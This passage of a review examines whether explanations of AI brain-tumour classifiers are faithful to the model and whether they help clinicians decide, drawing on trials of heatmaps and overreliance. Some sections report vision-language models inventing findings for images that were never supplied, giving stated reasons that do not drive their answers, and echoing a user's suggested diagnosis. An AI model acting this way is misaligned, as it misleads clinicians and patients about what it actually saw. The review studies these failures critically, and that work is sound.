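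Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is There a Tumor?*, link clinical terms to places in the image. They assembled 180,000 sets, each with an image, an outline and a written rationale, and had expert radiologists assess the quality. Their model learns where each clinical concept appears without anyone having to outline every concept separately. They report that it detects and segments tumours better than other models. That suggests the rationales helped in training, but it doesn't establish that the terms shown for a particular scan determined its result.

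Other systems use separate software for the image analysis and a language model only for the wording. *PerFact* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs segmentation and classification on a three-dimensional brain scan, turns the results into a sentence of facts and gives that sentence to a vision-language model, which writes the report. Five different models trained in the same way produced reports that differed only slightly in quality, and the facts in the prompt mattered much more. A doctor could presumably correct a wrong fact and have the report rewritten, but using a better language model won't reveal a tumour that the classifier has missed.

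In a study of breast MRI, *Reading the Mask*, Sharma and Kumar (2026) measured features of each tumour from its outline and from the way it took up contrast, and restricted the language model to expressing those measurements. Its 3,012 rationales scored 99.98% for faithfulness to the measurements. But the measurements depended on the quality of the outlines. Agreement between measurements from experts' outlines and those from automatic ones fell from 0.832 where the automatic outline was good to 0.549 where it had missed the tumour. Neither the rationales nor the measurements explained why the network had drawn the outline where it did.

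The same gap can arise when software refines a heatmap before describing it. *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning* (2026) presents a framework in which a segmentation module refines a classifier's coarse heatmap into a precise tumour outline and a language model provides explanations. A precise outline is easier to describe in words, but if the original heatmap partly highlighted an eyeball, refining it into a tumour outline would remove the evidence of the classifier's fault.

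### Are the stated reasons the ones the model used?

Vision-language models produce the finding and the reasons together. Many learn from radiologists' reports, including Prima, the brain MRI model in *Learning neuroimaging models from health system-scale data* (2025), which was built by matching scans with summaries of their reports. A model that has learned from enough reports can write a convincing one without using the scan, so fluent reasons are weak evidence that it did.

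The simplest test is to question a model without giving it the scan. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models questions about images without attaching any. On average, every model confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. They also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a nonexistent brain MRI 200 times, and did the same for four other kinds of medical image. Diagnoses of disease outnumbered normal findings and refusals combined.

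Carnegie Mellon University reports less alarming results from a study of about 11,700 responses by Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini to questions about chest X-rays, brain MRI and skin images that were not attached. The models declined to answer about 82% of the time because there was no image, and invented a diagnosis the other 18%. The wording of the questions may account for much of the difference, since Asadi and colleagues found that instructions commonly used in testing raised the rate of invention for most models to between 90% and 100%. Hospital software can easily check that a scan is attached, but it is much harder to detect when a model does not use an attached scan.

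A high score on a medical test doesn't show that a model is using the images. Without any images, the models in *Mirage* kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on standard tests, because the questions contained so many hints about the answers. Abbasi, Nerrise and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroQA*, therefore built a set of 56,953 questions about three-dimensional brain scans and removed many of the hints. On the public test questions with fixed answers, the best vision-language model scored 47.5%, below the 49.4% scored by always choosing the most common answer for each type of question.

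Two junior doctors averaged 48.9% on a sample of the same questions, so the models' low scores don't simply mean that they can't read scans. Many of the correct answers come from software measurements or clinical tests that nobody can read off a scan by eye. Newer models have come out since. Still, the result gives no sign that the models were getting much information from the images.

A more direct test is to change the model's stated reasons and check whether its answer changes to match. Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) did this in *Position, Not Provenance*, using two medical models and a collection of radiology images that includes head scans. If a model had written that a mass was on the left, for example, they changed "left" to "right", kept the rest, and had the model continue from the edited text as if it were its own. The answer changed to match the edit 73.5% of the time for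 LLaVA-Med and 61.6% for MedGemma. The written reasoning therefore usually affected the answer, but in a large minority of cases the answer didn't follow from it. Both models were worst at following changes of side, and the side of a mass matters a great deal to a neurosurgeon.

This tests only the step from the words to the answer, so a model could invent a mass, reason from it correctly and pass. When Bhowal and colleagues presented the edited text as outside evidence and told the models to trust it, LLaVA-Med adopted the new answer 33.3% of the time and MedGemma 55.9%, although the image had not changed. In the dialogue that Chockler proposes, a radiologist who types "I think there is a mass in the left temporal lobe" and gets agreement may therefore only be seeing their own suggestion repeated. Asking for the model's findings before revealing the suspicion would be wiser.

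Masking can also test whether the words of a report come from the image. *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) proposes a method that takes each phrase of a report, uses a second model to find the region it refers to, disrupts that region and asks the first model the same question again. If the report still mentions "a bright mass in the left temporal lobe" after the mass has gone from the image, the phrase probably didn't come from that region. The second model may pick the wrong region, in which case the result is little evidence about the phrase.

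If the method finds no region, it disrupts the entire image. This would probably happen with "no mass seen", since the phrase doesn't refer to a particular place. The test could then show whether the model needed the scan to write the phrase, but not whether it used the patch in the left temporal lobe.

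## Do explanations help clinicians decide better and trust rightly?

An explanation can be faithful to the classifier and still not help the doctor who reads it. To learn whether explanations improve decisions, researchers have to show them to doctors and count the doctors' mistakes. They most need to look at what doctors do when the classifier is wrong.

### When trust is well placed

A doctor's trust in a classifier is well placed if she accepts its correct labels and rejects its wrong ones. Accepting a wrong label is called overreliance. Rejecting a correct label is also a mistake, because she loses the classifier's help.

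Suppose the classifier labels a share *a* of the scans correctly. Let *r* be the share of its right labels that the doctor ends up agreeing with, and *w* the share of its wrong labels that she ends up agreeing with. With only two possible labels, a doctor who disagrees with a wrong label is right, so

her accuracy = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *w*)

Trust is perfectly placed when *r* is 1 and *w* is 0. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of scans, and a doctor accepts 90% of its right labels and 50% of its wrong ones. Her accuracy is 0.86. A heatmap then makes her more trusting, so she accepts 95% of the right labels and 75% of the wrong ones. Her accuracy rises to 0.88, but she catches half as many of the classifier's errors.

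If the same classifier were right on only 60% of scans at another hospital, the same change in her behaviour would lower her accuracy from 0.74 to 0.67. Asare's tests on outside images showed that a drop in the classifier's accuracy is a realistic worry.

The doctor would report more trust at both hospitals, so a rise in reported trust is not a gain in itself. Even a rise in accuracy doesn't show that the heatmap helped her tell right labels from wrong ones. A useful experiment has to include some wrong labels and separate their results from the rest.

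### Thirty-five neurosurgeons and 25 scans

Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024) ran the trial most directly relevant to brain tumours, reported in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*. They recruited 35 neurosurgeons across Canada, 21 of them still in training, and asked each to read 25 brain MRI scans online. All the patients had a glioma, and the surgeons had to decide whether it was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade, or a glioma of grade II or III. The researchers knew the right answer from pathology.

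The classifier was right on 22 of the 25 scans, or 88%. The researchers explained its labels with SmoothGrad heatmaps, which they picked from 16 methods as the most faithful to the classifier. For each scan in the survey, a surgeon first gave a grade unaided, then saw the classifier's label and could change the grade. Finally, the surgeon saw the heatmap and gave a last answer.

The surgeons' average accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the label and 88.5% with the heatmap added. The improvement from the label was statistically significant (*p* = 0.002), but the further improvement from the heatmap was not (*p* = 0.35). With or without heatmaps, the assisted surgeons did not do significantly better than the classifier alone.

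Jin and colleagues also counted how individual decisions changed, which makes it possible to separate the scans that the classifier labelled correctly from the three that it didn't. These are the shares of decisions that the surgeons got right:

| Classifier's label | Surgeon alone | With the label | With label and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (670 decisions) | 86% | 91% | 92% |
| Wrong (89 decisions) | 56% | 47% | 48% |

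The label improved the surgeons' answers on scans where it was right and worsened them on scans where it was wrong, but they didn't follow it blindly. They switched to the classifier's answer in 36 of the 94 cases (38%) where they had been wrong and it was right, and in 8 of the 50 cases (16%) where they had been right and it was wrong.

The heatmap made almost no difference, even on the wrongly labelled scans, where it should have helped most. After seeing it, the surgeons changed only 13 of 759 decisions, nine for the better and four for the worse. On the wrongly labelled scans, they made a net one more correct decision. The bottom row is based on only three scans, so its percentages could easily be different with another three.

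There was plenty of room for improvement. In 720 of the 759 cases, either the surgeon's unaided answer or the classifier's was right, so surgeons who always knew which of the two to believe would have reached about 95%. Their final answers were right in 659 cases, or 87%. (This is slightly lower than the 88.5% above, which averages over surgeons, including six who dropped out partway.)

The surgeons' comments suggest why the heatmaps did so little. One wondered whether a highlighted patch was the dead tissue at the centre of the tumour, but ruled that out because there was more dead tissue in the temporal lobe and the heatmap had left it uncoloured. The surgeons also rated how closely each heatmap matched their own judgement, from 0 to 10. The heatmap for one correctly labelled scan averaged 3.1 and the one for a wrongly labelled scan averaged 6.7, so a surgeon who went by appearances would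 have trusted the wrong label more. (The researchers do raise a question about the reference label of that second scan.)

Before showing each heatmap, the survey asked surgeons whether they wanted to see it. Two-thirds said yes for fewer than 30% of the scans, five never did, and three always did. Surgeons were more likely to want a heatmap when they disagreed with the classifier. This supports offering explanations on request, at least to surgeons who have already formed a view of the scan.

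### What a fixed order can't show

The surgeons always saw the heatmap last, after they had answered twice. People are often reluctant to change an answer they have already given, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. Jin and colleagues accept that they can't separate the effect of anchoring from the effect of the heatmap. If the heatmap had appeared with the label, it might have changed more decisions, for better or worse.

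The trial also had no group that looked at each scan a second time without help from the classifier, so some of the improvement after the label appeared could have come from having another chance to think. This effect was probably small, because at that step the surgeons changed their answers only when the classifier disagreed with them.

A non-significant result also doesn't prove that the heatmap had no effect. The researchers used a pilot study to estimate that they needed 13 surgeons, basing this number on the large effect of the label. Detecting a benefit of one percentage point from the heatmap would take far more than 35.

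An explanation can seem more helpful than it is when clinicians read the same images first without it and then with it. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), three radiologists read 912 images in this order, with a Grad-CAM heatmap as the explanation. With the heatmap, their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% and they read about 25% faster. But they had already seen every image once, which could account for some of the gain in accuracy and perhaps most of the time saved.

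A stronger design gives one group of doctors the label alone and another group the label with an explanation. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* reports such an experiment, in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 79.1% when the AI gave no explanation and 83.8% when it did. The difference of 4.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3) is unlikely to be due to chance.

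Both groups had the same disease detection rate, 90.4%. If that rate is the sensitivity, the whole benefit came from fewer false alarms, with specificity rising from about 68% to 77%. This is the best evidence here that an explanation can improve doctors' decisions. Fewer false alarms would help in brain-scan triage, where they can far outnumber tumours, but the same effect would not reduce the number of missed tumours.

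### What ratings of trust are worth

In the neurosurgeons' trial, trust in the classifier averaged 5.3 out of 10 at the start. It rose to 6.7 after the surgeons read a summary of the classifier's test results, before they saw any labels or heatmaps. After all 25 scans the average was 6.6, but individual surgeons' ratings had spread further apart. Their willingness to use the classifier in practice rose from 4.1 to 5.1 after the summary, then fell to 4.6.

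*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies of whether explanations raise clinicians' trust. Of the seven that involved medical images, four found that trust was higher with explanations, one was inconclusive and two found little or no effect. All ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias.

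All four positive results rely on what people reported about their own trust. One is the study in which ten doctors coloured in brain tumours by hand and then rated the software very highly. In another, 295 physicians in Taiwan said they were more inclined to trust and use AI whose results they found understandable. That may well be true, but it doesn't show whether they would have noticed a wrong result. The review also covers a study of chemotherapy prescriptions, in which explanations made 41 physicians and pharmacists more inclined to accept the AI's recommendations but did not help them identify the incorrect ones.

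This may be partly because doctors trust reasons that resemble their own. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that, for images on which the doctor and the AI agreed, trust was slightly higher when their reasons overlapped more. The correlation was only 0.087, so other factors matter much more.

A larger and more recent review comes from Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*. They found 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of medical-imaging AI. This is how they classify the results of the studies that explicitly measured each outcome:

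| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety (resisting wrong output) | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The row on wrong output has the fewest studies and the worst results. The first three rows look more encouraging, but the one on decisions is probably too favourable. Ud Din and colleagues list the neurosurgeons' trial among the positive results because accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%. Most of that rise came from the AI's label, and they acknowledge elsewhere in the review that the heatmap added no significant improvement. Other results in the row may also include gains that came from the AI's prediction rather than the explanation.

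Most of the studies are also small, with a median of ten participants. Only eight had a low risk of bias by the review's standard, which requires at least 20 participants. (The numbers of low-, moderate- and high-risk studies add up to 52, so one of the counts must be wrong.) Two of the eight are surveys in which clinicians rated explanations favourably, but such ratings can't show whether anyone decided better. In another, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood what the AI showed them. In a study of breast cancer diagnosis with 28 clinicians, more detailed explanations were harder to understand, left trust unchanged and lowered accuracy.

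### The 118 people who preferred altered images

Ud Din and colleagues consider one of the eight studies, Mertes and colleagues (2022), the most rigorous of all. Mertes and colleagues randomly assigned 118 people to see counterfactual images, LIME heatmaps or LRP heatmaps. They calculated the sample size they needed in advance and used established questionnaires. Participants who saw the counterfactual images understood the AI better, trusted it more and were more satisfied with the explanations.

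The participants weren't medical experts, although the review counts them among its 861 clinicians. A layperson may like an altered image because it is easy to compare with the original, while a radiologist may notice at once that the altered tissue looks wrong. The reported benefits include greater trust, which is a benefit only if the AI is reliable.

Mertes and colleagues made their counterfactual images with GANterfactual, the method that later gave Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues nearly the same picture for every brain slice. It may have worked better on the images that Mertes and colleagues used, but people's satisfaction with an explanation doesn't show whether it reflects the classifier.

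### What happens when the AI is wrong

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) deliberately gave clinicians a biased model. Hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Two cases came without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see image-based explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

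The clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73.0%. Adding the changes that McKnight's Senior Living reported gives these figures:

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that regulators had suggested explanations as a way to limit this kind of harm, but that nobody had established whether they worked. In this experiment they mostly didn't work, recovering about two points and leaving clinicians nine points less accurate than with no AI.

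Prinster and colleagues (2024, *Radiology*) compared two kinds of explanation for chest X-rays. Each physician assessed eight cases with sometimes wrong suggestions from a simulated AI assistant. A "local" explanation highlighted the most important parts of the image, while a "global" explanation showed similar images from earlier cases (RSNA, *AI influences diagnostic decisions*). When the AI was right, the physicians' accuracy averaged 92.8% with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was wrong, their accuracy averaged 23.6% and 26.1%, respectively.

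Highlighting part of the image therefore made the physicians more likely to accept a right answer but did not help them reject a wrong one. On these figures, local explanations give higher overall accuracy than the other kind whenever the AI is right more than a quarter of the time. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would choose local explanations, but its doctors would still accept most of the AI's mistakes. Every suggestion came with one of the two kinds of explanation, so the comparison can't show whether either is better than no explanation.

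Experiments that Ud Din and colleagues discuss had similar results. In one, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms, and neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical descriptions reduced their reliance on incorrect suggestions. The researchers had designed those explanations by hand, so a faulty explanation algorithm can't explain the result. In another study, ten clinicians followed 86% of an AI's predictions, some of which were deliberately wrong, whatever form the explanation took.

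Doctors may not examine an explanation more closely when they most need it. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran and colleagues (2024) tracked where intensive-care physicians looked while assessing six simulated patients with sepsis. Some of the AI's treatment advice was unsafe. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the physicians paid no more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

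### Explanations that make the doctor compare

A doctor can glance at a highlighted image and move on. Ud Din and colleagues think explanations work better when they make doctors weigh alternatives. The only two positive safety results in their review come from studies that Cabitza and colleagues designed to do this. In one, 16 doctors saw similar past cases instead of a heatmap, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In the other, ten clinicians saw the evidence for and against a diagnosis, which improved their accuracy and their sense of when to trust the AI.

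These studies are small, and showing similar cases isn't enough by itself. The global explanations in Prinster's experiment also consisted of similar cases, and the physicians still answered incorrectly in about three-quarters of the cases where the advice was wrong. Making the doctor consider the opposite answer may matter more. For a "tumour" label, software could show the closest healthy scans next to the closest scans with a tumour and prompt the doctor to say which group the patient's scan resembles.

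Different explanations can also expose different faults. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), radiologists worked with several explanations of an AI that staged cancers. One let them check individual lesions, so they could spot a lesion the AI had got wrong but not a mistake in how it combined the lesions into a stage. Another earned the most trust because it followed clinical reasoning, though it took more mental effort to use. A third was too abstract to be very useful, but it lowered the radiologists' confidence when it revealed errors in the AI's overall decision-making. If a study measured only trust ratings, this drop in confidence would count as a failure.

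### How much carries over to brain scans

Evidence on brain scans is weaker than the number of studies suggests. Eight of the 51 studies in the 2026 review concern the brain, and the neurosurgeons' trial is the only one on brain tumours with a low risk of bias. Hafeez and colleagues also found very few papers on neurological imaging that had asked medical experts for feedback. In one, the developers of a glioma segmentation program interviewed two neurosurgeons at a hospital in Ulm, who considered Grad-CAM a valuable addition. Their opinion is a reason to run a trial, which would still be needed to show whether Grad-CAM improves clinicians' decisions.

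Radiologists reading brain scans probably respond to wrong AI advice much as doctors do elsewhere. Neurosurgeons, hospital physicians and radiologists, working on quite different tasks, all became less accurate or kept relying on the AI when it was wrong. The size of the effect may differ for brain scans, since it depends on how hard the images are and how often the AI errs.

Whether explanations help also depends on the reader's expertise. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube and colleagues (2023) showed 117 emergency and internal medicine physicians and 106 radiologists advice with or without annotations on the X-ray. The annotations significantly improved the non-radiologists' accuracy but not the radiologists'. A marked area on a brain scan may likewise help an emergency doctor more than a neuroradiologist.

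Overreliance could be worse in triage than in these experiments. The neurosurgeons formed their own opinion before they saw the label, whereas a radiologist working through a sorted list knows the label before opening the scan. Misses are also much rarer in practice than in a trial. The classifier in the neurosurgeons' trial was wrong on three of 25 scans, whereas the imaginary classifier from the first section was wrong on only one "no tumour" label in 892 at a prevalence of 1%. A radiologist could read hundreds of correctly labelled healthy scans in a row and reasonably stop expecting a miss.

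None of these experiments tests an explanation of "no tumour" on a brain scan. A suitable trial would use scans that a real classifier had labelled "no tumour", including some with tumours it had missed, and randomly assign radiologists to see either the label alone or the label with an explanation, such as a net of healthy tissue. It would count how many of the missed tumours each group found and how many healthy patients each group sent for further tests. A net that reassured radiologists about every scan would score well on trust but might cause them to overlook more tumours.

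### Should validation come before explanation?

If explanations do so little to expose errors, hospitals might do better to put the effort into testing the classifier. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued this in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021.

Ghassemi and her co-authors argue that because a heatmap shows only where the important pixels are, the doctor has to guess what about them mattered, and she tends to assume that the classifier saw what she would have looked for. The heatmap may also be wrong, so it can't justify trusting or rejecting the label for a particular patient. Medicine already accepts some drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they are safe and effective. Ghassemi and her co-authors want AI to be accepted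 on the same basis, after thorough validation at the hospital that developed the classifier and at others. They warn against requiring explanations for clinical use.

Later experiments mostly support what they say about doctors. Clinicians in Jabbour's study received explanations for a biased model and still followed it. Validation could have revealed the bias before anyone used the model, if the test data included the patients the bias affected.

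That condition is the main weakness of the argument. If the test data contain the same shortcut as the training data, a classifier that relies on it will still pass the test. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a large hospital database. A closer look showed that a visit from a priest was among its strongest predictors. The model could look accurate on records from the same hospital but fail at one where priests visit at other times. The article also cites DeGrave and colleagues, who used heatmaps and generated images to examine classifiers that detected COVID-19 on chest images. ReX's explanations for brain scans drew attention to the eyeballs.

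An auditor who finds such a thing can test it directly. The auditor needs the explanation only for ideas about what to test, so it can be wrong fairly often and still be useful. Ghassemi and her co-authors accept that explanations can be useful for examining how a model behaves in general, so much of the disagreement is about their use by a doctor with a single patient.

That doctor can learn from validation that only about 8% of the imaginary classifier's alarms are right, but not which ones. A marked area at least gives her somewhere to look first, and some of the neurosurgeons said that heatmaps helped them locate lesions that are easy to miss. If she uses the heatmap only as a search aid and judges the tissue herself, it matters more that the marks fall on tumours than that they are faithful to the classifier, and a segmentation program might work better.

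Defenders of explanations also argue from accountability. The radiologist remains legally responsible for the reading, so it seems unfair to make her answer for accepting a label that came without reasons. But an explanation helps her meet that responsibility only if it helps her notice mistakes, and on present evidence a heatmap seldom does. It could even make her position worse, because she would have to explain why she accepted a wrong label after seeing the heatmap. It would probably help her more to know how often the classifier misses small tumours or fails on scans from her own hospital's machine.

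Hospitals can't always get that information either. In *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a small review of 24 studies, Fahad, Sadib and colleagues (2026) found that many of the high accuracies came from internal tests or curated public collections, and that only one study examined clinicians' trust. One brain-tumour detector with three kinds of heatmap had a reported accuracy of 99.83%, but there was little evidence of how it would perform on new patients. A hospital considering such a product would have to do the external validation itself before it could choose between validation and explanation.
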